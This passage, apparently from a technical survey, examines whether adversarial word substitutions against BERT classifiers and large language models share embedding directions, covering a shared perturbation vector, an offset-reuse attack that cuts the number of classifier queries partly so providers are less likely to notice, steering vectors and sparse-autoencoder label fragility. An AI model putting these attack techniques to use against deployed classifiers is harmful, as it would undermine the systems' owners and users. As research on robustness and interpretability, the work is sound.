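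| Length of the vector | Accuracy on SST-2 with the computed vector | Accuracy with one random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 92.9% |
| 0.15 | 70.4% | 93.0% |
| 0.2 | 58.5% | 93.1% |

At the greatest length, the computed vector left an average of 83.5% of each token's five nearest neighbours unchanged, compared with 88.8% for the random vector. The two vectors disturbed the neighbourhoods to a similar extent, but only the computed vector had much effect on the classifier. The errors could therefore occur without words moving close to words with other meanings.

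The result also held outside film reviews. On QNLI, a task in which the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, a vector of length 0.2 reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 49.9%. That is about what we would expect if the vector pushed almost every text towards the same label. Gao and Oates also tried giving each word in the vocabulary its own vector. On SST-2 this was slightly less effective than the shared vector, reducing accuracy to 60.8%, perhaps because each vector was trained on fewer examples.

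A shared, effective direction therefore need not have a readable meaning, and showing that it has one would take separate evidence. A tester could compute Gao and Oates' vector for a classifier and measure its cosine with directions for formality, sentiment and number, each taken from a list of word pairs. In BERT's 768 dimensions, a random vector's cosine with a given direction would fall outside ±0.07 only about one time in twenty. Even with a cosine of 0.3, 91% of the vector's squared length would be perpendicular to that direction.

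Splitting the adversarial pairs by the correct label of their texts also helps distinguish the classifier's sensitivity from word rarity. The attacker has to push the classifier towards "negative" in a positive review and towards "positive" in a negative one. If the shared component comes from the classifier's sensitivity, the offsets from the two kinds of review should tend to point in opposite directions. If it comes from rarity, they should point the same way, because the substitutes are rarer in both. But this test can't separate meaningless sensitivity from a real effect of formality. If formal wording pushes the classifier towards "negative", attackers should make positive reviews more formal and negative reviews less formal, which would also produce opposite offsets.

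### Reusing the offset of a successful substitution

Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, built an attack on the assumption that a direction that worked once will work again. They wanted the attacker to run the classifier fewer times, since companies may charge for each run or notice the traffic. Their method collects a word's nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. When a substitution lowers the classifier's confidence, the method computes the offset from the original word to the substitute. For the next word in the text, it tries only the neighbours whose offsets have the highest cosine similarity to the most effective offset so far. In their version of TextFooler's search, it tried about 30 of 100 neighbours.

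Against a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews, reusing offsets reduced the average number of runs from 1,134 to 829. The classifier's accuracy under attack also fell from 13.6% to 11.2%, and the attack changed 4.2% of the words instead of 6.1%. (Li and Yang reduced the runs much further, to 430, with a separate method for deciding which words to replace. Combining the two methods brought the number to 404.)

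Trying fewer candidates saves runs even if the choice of candidates is useless. But the lower accuracy and the smaller share of changed words suggest that the earlier offset carried some information, because a useless choice would normally weaken an attack. Li and Yang did not compare their method with 30 neighbours chosen at random, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the direction and how much from other differences, such as the number of neighbours the attack started with.

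Even if the direction helps, it may not correspond to a meaning we can name. The most effective offset so far is a rough estimate of the gradient, and reusing it could work because nearby words in a text have similar gradients. Word rarity could also explain why reuse works, since an offset from a common word to a rare one would favour another substitution of the same kind. The method reuses offsets only within a single text, so it gives little evidence about a direction shared by the whole collection.

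One detail suggests that the offsets reflect a property of the words themselves. Li and Yang measured them in counter-fitted space, while the classifier uses BERT's embeddings. An arbitrary direction in BERT would have no reason to correspond to a direction in a different space, whereas sentiment, formality and frequency can affect both.

An easy check would be to rerun the attack with 30 random neighbours, the 30 closest, the 30 rarest, and the 30 whose offsets point most nearly in the opposite direction. If the rarest neighbours work as well as Li and Yang's choice, word frequency is the simpler explanation.

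### A causal test on new words

These controls all compare existing offsets. To find out whether a direction causes errors, the tester has to move new words along it and run the classifier.

The direction should come from word pairs that no attacker selected. As the calculation showed, 50 random offsets chosen for their effect on the classifier can have an average close to the gradient. Moving words along that average would cause many errors, whatever label a researcher gave it. To test formality, a researcher could have judges rate pairs of everyday and formal verbs, keep only pairs whose two words have similar frequencies, and average their unit offsets in the classifier's embedding space. None of these verbs should appear in the test.

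The tester then takes texts that the classifier labels correctly, picks a new word in each, and adds a vector of fixed length to its embedding, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The same word should receive each of the following vectors in turn:

- the formality direction and its opposite;
- many random directions, including offsets between unrelated neighbouring words, rescaled to the same length;
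- the frequency direction;
- the gradient at that word.

It makes sense to try several lengths, as Gao and Oates did, including the typical length of the attack's real offsets. For each length, the tester can calculate

relative effect = (increase with formality − increase with random directions) / (increase with the gradient − increase with random directions)

where each increase is the average rise in the classifier's error. For very short steps and gradients of similar length, this is roughly the average cosine between the formality direction and the gradient. A value near 0 means that formality matters no more than a random direction, and a value near 1 means that it is about as harmful as a step of that length can be. The gradient is a less reliable upper limit for long steps, because it may change along the way.

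Suppose the error rate in positive reviews rises by 6 percentage points with the formality direction, 1 point with random directions and 41 points with the gradient. Subtracting the random rise from the other two gives a relative effect of 5/40, or 0.125. The classifier does respond to formality, but it is mostly vulnerable to changes in other directions. If the frequency direction also produces a rise of 6 points, the tester should subtract that direction from the formality direction and repeat the test with what remains, scaled to the same length. A step opposite to the formality direction should reduce the error rate in these reviews, or at least not increase it. If steps towards and away from formality increase it equally, the classifier is reacting to the size of the step, and the claim that formal wording pushes it towards "negative" is wrong.

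Most of these steps end at points in the embedding space that don't correspond to any word, so the last part of the test needs real substitutions. The tester takes everyday words not used earlier, replaces them with formal ones that no attack has tried, and compares the classifier's errors with those caused by substitutes that are equally rare and equally distant from the original words but no more formal. Judges have to confirm that the correct label stays the same in both groups. If the formal substitutes cause no more errors than the others, formality doesn't explain the attack's success, even if the offsets are parallel and the artificial steps had an effect.

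## Repeating the test inside large language models

Word2vec gives *bought* the same vector in every sentence. A large language model also starts from a fixed embedding for each token, but each layer then computes a new hidden state that depends on the context. A model with 32 layers therefore produces at least 32 offsets for the same substitution in the same sentence, and the tester has to choose which to compare.

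### Which vectors to compare

Most large language models predict the next token from the ones before it. At each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and a feed-forward step adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. If e is the embedding of the original token and e* that of its substitute, then

offset at layer k = (e* − e) + Σ (change in attention output + change in feed-forward output), summed over layers 1 to k

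In "I bought this blender in May and I love it", replacing *bought* with *purchased* changes the hidden state of every token after the first *I*. The first *I* is unaffected because the model processes text from left to right. The last word, *it*, has the same embedding in both versions, so e* − e is zero there, and the whole offset in its hidden state comes from information that attention carried over from the changed word.

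The tester should compare offsets at the last token of the replaced word to find out how the model represents the relation between the two words. Comparing them at the end of the text, where the model computes its answer, makes more sense for finding out what produced the error.

The tester also needs to check how much the offset depends on the sentence. One way is to measure it with *bought* and *purchased* in several other sentences and after a neutral phrase. If the offsets for this pair differ as much as the offsets for different pairs, the pair has no stable offset to compare. If the offsets are similar across sentences, the tester can average them, but fifty sentences with *bought* and *purchased* still count as one word pair.

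Tokenisation is a further difficulty, because a rare synonym may split into more tokens than the original word, which shifts the position of every later token. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares hidden states before and after several kinds of change, and notes that its figures for synonyms mix these tokenisation effects with the change in representation. The simplest remedy is to analyse pairs with equal numbers of tokens separately. For substitutions chosen using the gradient, the paper uses a random token at the same position as a control. A candidate that the attack rejected would be a stricter control, since a random token usually makes the sentence nonsensical.

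The choice of layer also matters. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote computer code without changing its meaning and measured the cosine similarity between a model's hidden states before and after. The similarity was high in the middle layers and dropped again at the last one, so the study took its offsets from a middle layer. That is a sensible starting point, although two similar hidden states can still differ in any direction. The tester should choose the layer using word pairs that are left out of the test itself, because trying all 32 layers and reporting the best one makes a good result by chance more likely.

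### Analogy arithmetic in Llama-2-7b

Word2vec arithmetic works on some hidden states. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, repeated Mikolov and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7b, an open model from 2023. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and saved the hidden state of the word's last token at a chosen layer. They then computed, for example, Athens − Greece + China and checked whether *Beijing* was the nearest word. Accuracy was 47% with the raw hidden states and 80% after a transformation that kept mainly information about meaning.

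The transformation uses the model's attention heads, the parts that copy information from earlier tokens. When a head reads a hidden state h, it passes on OVh, where O and V are matrices that belong to the head. In earlier work, the same laboratory had found that some heads copy the meanings of words and others copy exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of 80 heads of the first kind,

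L = Σ OV, summed over the 80 heads

and multiplied every hidden state by L. Because L is linear, L(Athens) − L(Greece) equals L(Athens − Greece), so the transformation acts directly on the offset and removes whatever these heads would not pass on. A tester could apply the same L to the offsets of adversarial substitutions and see whether they become more parallel.

For capital cities, arithmetic in this space was as accurate as the model's own answers after it saw five examples. The matrices of the heads that copy exact tokens worked better for spelling changes, raising accuracy on analogies such as *code* to *coding* and *dance* to *dancing* from about 30% to about 80%. Noun plurals worked in both spaces, but the step from *search* to *searches* worked only in the space of the token-copying heads. An adversarial substitution can change both meaning and spelling, so its offset is worth measuring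 in both spaces.

The transformed space is also much smaller, since Feucht and colleagues could keep only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions without losing accuracy. The cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.063 in 256, so chance similarities are four times as large in the smaller space. The test should therefore compare true pairs with shuffled pairs separately in each space.

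Feucht and colleagues report that wrong answers were often one of the words in the question, so they apparently did not exclude the input words from the search. That makes the 80% score better evidence than the same score on the standard test. But their test was easier in another respect, because they searched only the words in each task's own list. The currency list, for example, has 30 countries and so at most 60 words.

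With such a short list, an answer may be correct only because the offset leads towards capitals in general and *Beijing* is the one closest to *China*. Fournier and colleagues exposed this problem by shuffling the pairs. A tester could check for it by taking the offset from a mismatched pair, such as *Athens* and *Japan*. If that offset still leads from *China* to *Beijing*, the correct answers don't depend on matching capitals with their countries.

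*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) has the same difficulty. It tested six language models on tasks that included synonyms and antonyms, and found that question words and answer words formed separate clusters in a three-dimensional subspace. The paper presents this as support for the idea that the models use the subspace to solve the tasks. But two separate clusters would also make the offsets between wrongly paired words nearly parallel.

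Opposites and synonyms have the same symmetry problem. Feucht and colleagues did not expect the arithmetic to work for opposites. Their synonym pairs, such as *dangerous* and *hazardous*, could be expected to share a direction only if some independent rule determined which word in each pair came first.

All the inputs in this study were real words. The arithmetic produced a vector that need not match any word, but Feucht and colleagues only looked up its nearest neighbour and did not put the vector back into the model. Their accuracies therefore show where the hidden states lie but not what causes the model's answers. They mention some causal evidence on their project page. In 2023, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that late feed-forward steps in GPT2-Medium output a vector that makes the model answer *Warsaw* when added to *Poland*. That vector represents "capital of", which is very different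 from the difference between two synonyms.

### Tracing a shared representation with one altered example

A model could also treat a set of word pairs alike without representing their relation as a direction. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) test for shared representations without assuming any geometry. They train a model briefly on one altered example and measure which other examples this affects. The method changes the model's weights rather than adding a vector to an embedding or replacing a word in the test sentences.

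Their first illustration replaces *duck* with the invented word *glam* in "A duck quacks". Generally one to five training steps make *glam* more probable and *duck* less probable in that sentence. They then measure the transfer to another sentence:

transfer = log [p̃(glam) / p̃(duck)] − log [p(glam) / p(duck)]

p is the probability before the training and p̃ is the probability after. If the model represents the animal separately from the food, the change should transfer more to "The duck led her ducklings" than to a sentence about roast duck.

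In one experiment, Rozner and Shain compared two uses of the ending *-er*, as in *teacher* and *taller*. They trained RoBERTa-large to drop the ending from one word in one sentence, then tested it on other words. Between words with the same use of *-er*, the average transfer was 1.73, which multiplies the odds of the shorter form by about 5.6. Between words with different uses, it was 0.003. In a copy of the network with random weights, transfer depended mainly on whether the words shared a token.

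The next table shows how well transfer separates examples of the same kind from examples of different kinds. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance. The last two columns use the cosine between hidden states instead of transfer. The word senses come from 20 nouns, such as *square*, which can be a shape, a place in a town, a number or a company.

| Test and model | Transfer, trained model | Transfer, untrained model | Cosine, best layer | Cosine, last layer |
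|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of *-er*, RoBERTa-large | 0.889 | 0.518 | 0.893 | 0.657 |
| Uses of *-er*, ModernBERT-large | 0.857 | 0.537 | 0.883 | 0.722 |
| Word senses, RoBERTa-large | 0.845 | 0.515 | 0.889 | 0.816 |
| Word senses, ModernBERT-large | 0.871 | 0.553 | 0.801 | 0.769 |

The cosines do about as well as transfer if the researcher can pick the best layer after seeing the results. In the first row, picking the layer this way raises the AUC from 0.657 to 0.893, a much larger difference than many of the effects someone testing substitutions would look for.

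The untrained model is a useful control for other methods too. Rozner and Shain point out that a popular technique, which searches hidden states for a direction with a desired causal effect, also finds effective directions in networks with random weights. Anyone who fits a "formality direction" to a model's behaviour should therefore repeat the fit on an untrained copy.

One could apply the tracer to adversarial substitutions by training a model to give *purchased* a higher probability than *bought* in the blender review, then checking whether *assisted* becomes more likely relative to *helped* in other texts. If it does, the two replacements are related in some way inside the model, though their offsets may not be parallel. Training on one rare synonym might make rare words more likely in general, so the test needs control pairs matched for frequency. It should also start with single-token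 words, because the method worked less well on words with several tokens.

### Optimised prompts and the directions that separate them

Adversarial inputs come from a search, which can leave a recognisable trace in the hidden states even if that trace doesn't cause the model's behaviour. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied an extreme case in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. Their prompts look like gibberish, but a computer search assembled them so that a model would continue them much as it would an ordinary, readable prompt. The search uses real tokens rather than arbitrary vectors, but it replaces the whole prompt and doesn't try to preserve its meaning for a human reader, so these are not adversarial substitutions in the sense used here.

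Melamed and colleagues removed each token from the optimised prompts in turn and measured how much the model's probabilities for its continuations changed. One token usually had far more effect than the rest. This token was most often a punctuation mark, while nouns were the largest group overall. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern. In "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", removing the final full stop had about twice the effect of removing *Tom*. The importance of punctuation and nouns therefore doesn't explain what is special about the optimised prompts.

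A clearer difference is that the optimised prompts used rarer tokens than the ordinary ones for the two models whose training text Melamed and colleagues could examine. They suggest that rare tokens may be undertrained and so give the search a stronger signal. Rarity can therefore confound comparisons of hidden states, as it does comparisons of word embeddings.

They then trained simple classifiers on the last token's hidden state to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The classifiers were very accurate even with only a few dimensions, but did little better than chance at separating one set of ordinary prompts from another. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has an "adversarial" direction in those dimensions.

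However, Melamed and colleagues also set the most distinctive dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's ten most probable next tokens changed. They changed more than when random dimensions were zeroed, but in most layers the effect was about the same for ordinary prompts as for optimised ones. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models*, the group's own summary, concludes that the evidence does not support the idea that a simple dedicated subspace alone explains why these prompts work. The study covered 18 models, none with more than 3 billion parameters.

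For word substitutions, a direction that separates attacked texts from originals does not by itself explain the errors, because it might only separate texts with rare words from texts without them. A better test is to train the classifier to distinguish successful substitutions from equally rare unsuccessful ones, then remove the direction it finds and see whether the errors stop.

In the models trained to follow instructions, Melamed and colleagues also found that the predictions readable from the hidden states were similar for both prompts in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again near the end. In *TokDrift*, by contrast, similarity was high in the middle layers. The two studies used different inputs and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but a middle layer isn't automatically the right place to look for shared meaning.

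### Several steering vectors with the same effect

A causal test on hidden states would probably use a steering vector, a free vector added to a model's hidden states to change its output, for example to make it more formal. The usual method is to average the differences between the hidden states of paired, contrasting prompts, which gives an average offset for prompts instead of words. If adding the vector makes the output more formal, that does not necessarily show that the vector is the model's formality direction.

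Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this doesn't follow. For a small step, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change in output ≈ α × J × v

where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and the matrix J contains the rate at which each score changes with each entry of the hidden state. If there is a vector n for which J × n = 0, then v + n has the same effect as v, and so does v plus any multiple of n.

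In the toy space, when the gradient is (0, 2), only the second coordinate of a step affects the estimated error. The steps (3, 1) and (−5, 1) both raise it by 2, although the cosine between them is −0.87. We therefore can't determine from the model's response alone which of them is "the" direction.

The argument works only if J maps some direction to zero, and because J changes from prompt to prompt, it would have to map the same direction to zero for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that hidden states hardly vary in most dimensions, but they acknowledge that they did not check whether changes in these dimensions affect the output.

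They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and sentiment. When they added a random vector perpendicular to v, automatic classifiers gave the resulting texts nearly the same scores for the trait. This isn't very surprising, because the sum still contains all of v, and a random vector in thousands of dimensions will rarely have much to do with formality, even if the model has exactly one formality direction.

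The perpendicular vectors also changed the output more than the word "equivalent" suggests. The table shows distances between the model's scores for the next token.

| Model and trait | Adding v | Adding a perpendicular vector to v | Replacing v with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.73 | 40.93 | 57.78 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 67.56 | 62.79 | 86.21 |
| Llama, formality | 119.12 | 64.36 | 136.58 |
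| Llama, sentiment | 87.67 | 61.84 | 100.94 |

In Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved the scores almost as far as the steering vector had. Replacing v with a random vector moved them further, as Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but the replacement removes the effect of v as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are perpendicular, the distance for formality in Qwen should be √(43.73² + 40.93²), or 59.9, close to the measured 57.78. The same calculation for Llama gives 135.4, and the measured distance is 136.58. The comparison is therefore no evidence that the models ignore the perpendicular vectors. The trait score stayed nearly constant, but the output as a whole changed.

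A second, more relevant experiment compared two vectors, one computed from average differences and the other from the direction in which the hidden states varied most. The cosine between them ranged from −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, to +0.32. Yet texts generated with the two vectors differed in the trait by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. One possible explanation for the Llama result is that neither vector changed the sentiment much, which a comparison with unsteered text would settle.

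A tester can still measure whether substitutions share a direction, because two real words in a given sentence fully determine the offset between them. Identifying which direction causes errors is harder. Even if moving hidden states along the average offset causes errors, only part of that offset may be responsible, and a quite different vector might cause the same errors.

Extra assumptions may narrow the choice. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) describes a model designed to recover concepts from hidden states. For real word pairs that differ in gender, number, comparison, tense or negation, the recovered differences had an average correlation above 0.86 within each category. These relations are among the most likely to have a regular form, and they do not include synonymy. The correlations would also need to be compared with those for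 shuffled pairs.

### Feature labels that change within the range of a synonym

A tester might try to identify the relation between two swapped words from labels instead of comparing directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that turns a hidden state into a short list of active "features". Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. If a feature labelled "formal language" became active whenever *purchased* replaced *bought*, the relation would seem to be formality.

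Ladner and Althoff (2026) show in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that such labels can be unstable. Their main example is the word *culture* in a sentence about culturing a laboratory sample, as processed by Google's Gemma 2 2B. Four of the eight strongest features at that word have biological labels, such as cellular processes and mould growth. Replacing *someone* with *somebody* earlier in the sentence changes the hidden state at *culture*, and this change defines a range of nearby hidden states. They searched that range for a point where the four biological features would drop out of the top eight.

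They found a point where only three features appear on both lists, out of 13 different features in total, an overlap of 3/13, or 0.23. The point is a free vector. It lies within the range of a synonym swap, but it isn't the hidden state that the word *somebody* produces, so the example doesn't show that swapping in *somebody* would remove the biological labels. Like Khashabi and colleagues' prompts, it shows that misleading points exist but not how common they are.

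Ladner and Althoff also ran larger tests on five models, again using a search. In these tests, the range was a box spanning the lowest to the highest observed value of each coordinate. In the toy space, the box around *bought* at (20, 10) and *purchased* at (23, 11) also contains (23, 10), which combines one coordinate from each word but has no word there. With thousands of coordinates, nearly all of the box consists of such mixtures.

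When these tests replaced one synonym and compared the 20 strongest features, the average overlap across layers was 0.78 for the same Gemma autoencoder (about 17 or 18 shared features out of 20) and 0.37 for GPT-2's (about 11). The effect therefore varies a great deal between models, and 0.23 is not typical of Gemma. The searched points are also meant to be bad cases, so an ordinary substitution would probably preserve more features.

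*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changed one real token at a time and, according to Ladner and Althoff, also found the features fragile. They add that the language model itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the texts when one word was replaced with a synonym, so some changes in the features may accurately reflect a change in the model. They also cite work in which autoencoders trained on the same model and the same data learned different features, so a label may depend on which autoencoder the tester used.

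A tester who uses feature labels should therefore read them from the hidden state that the real substitution produces, then repeat this with a second autoencoder. If the feature labeled "formal language" explains why some formal substitutes succeed, it should activate more often for them than for rejected candidates that are equally rare and formal. Finally, the tester should switch the feature off and see whether the model returns to its original answer.
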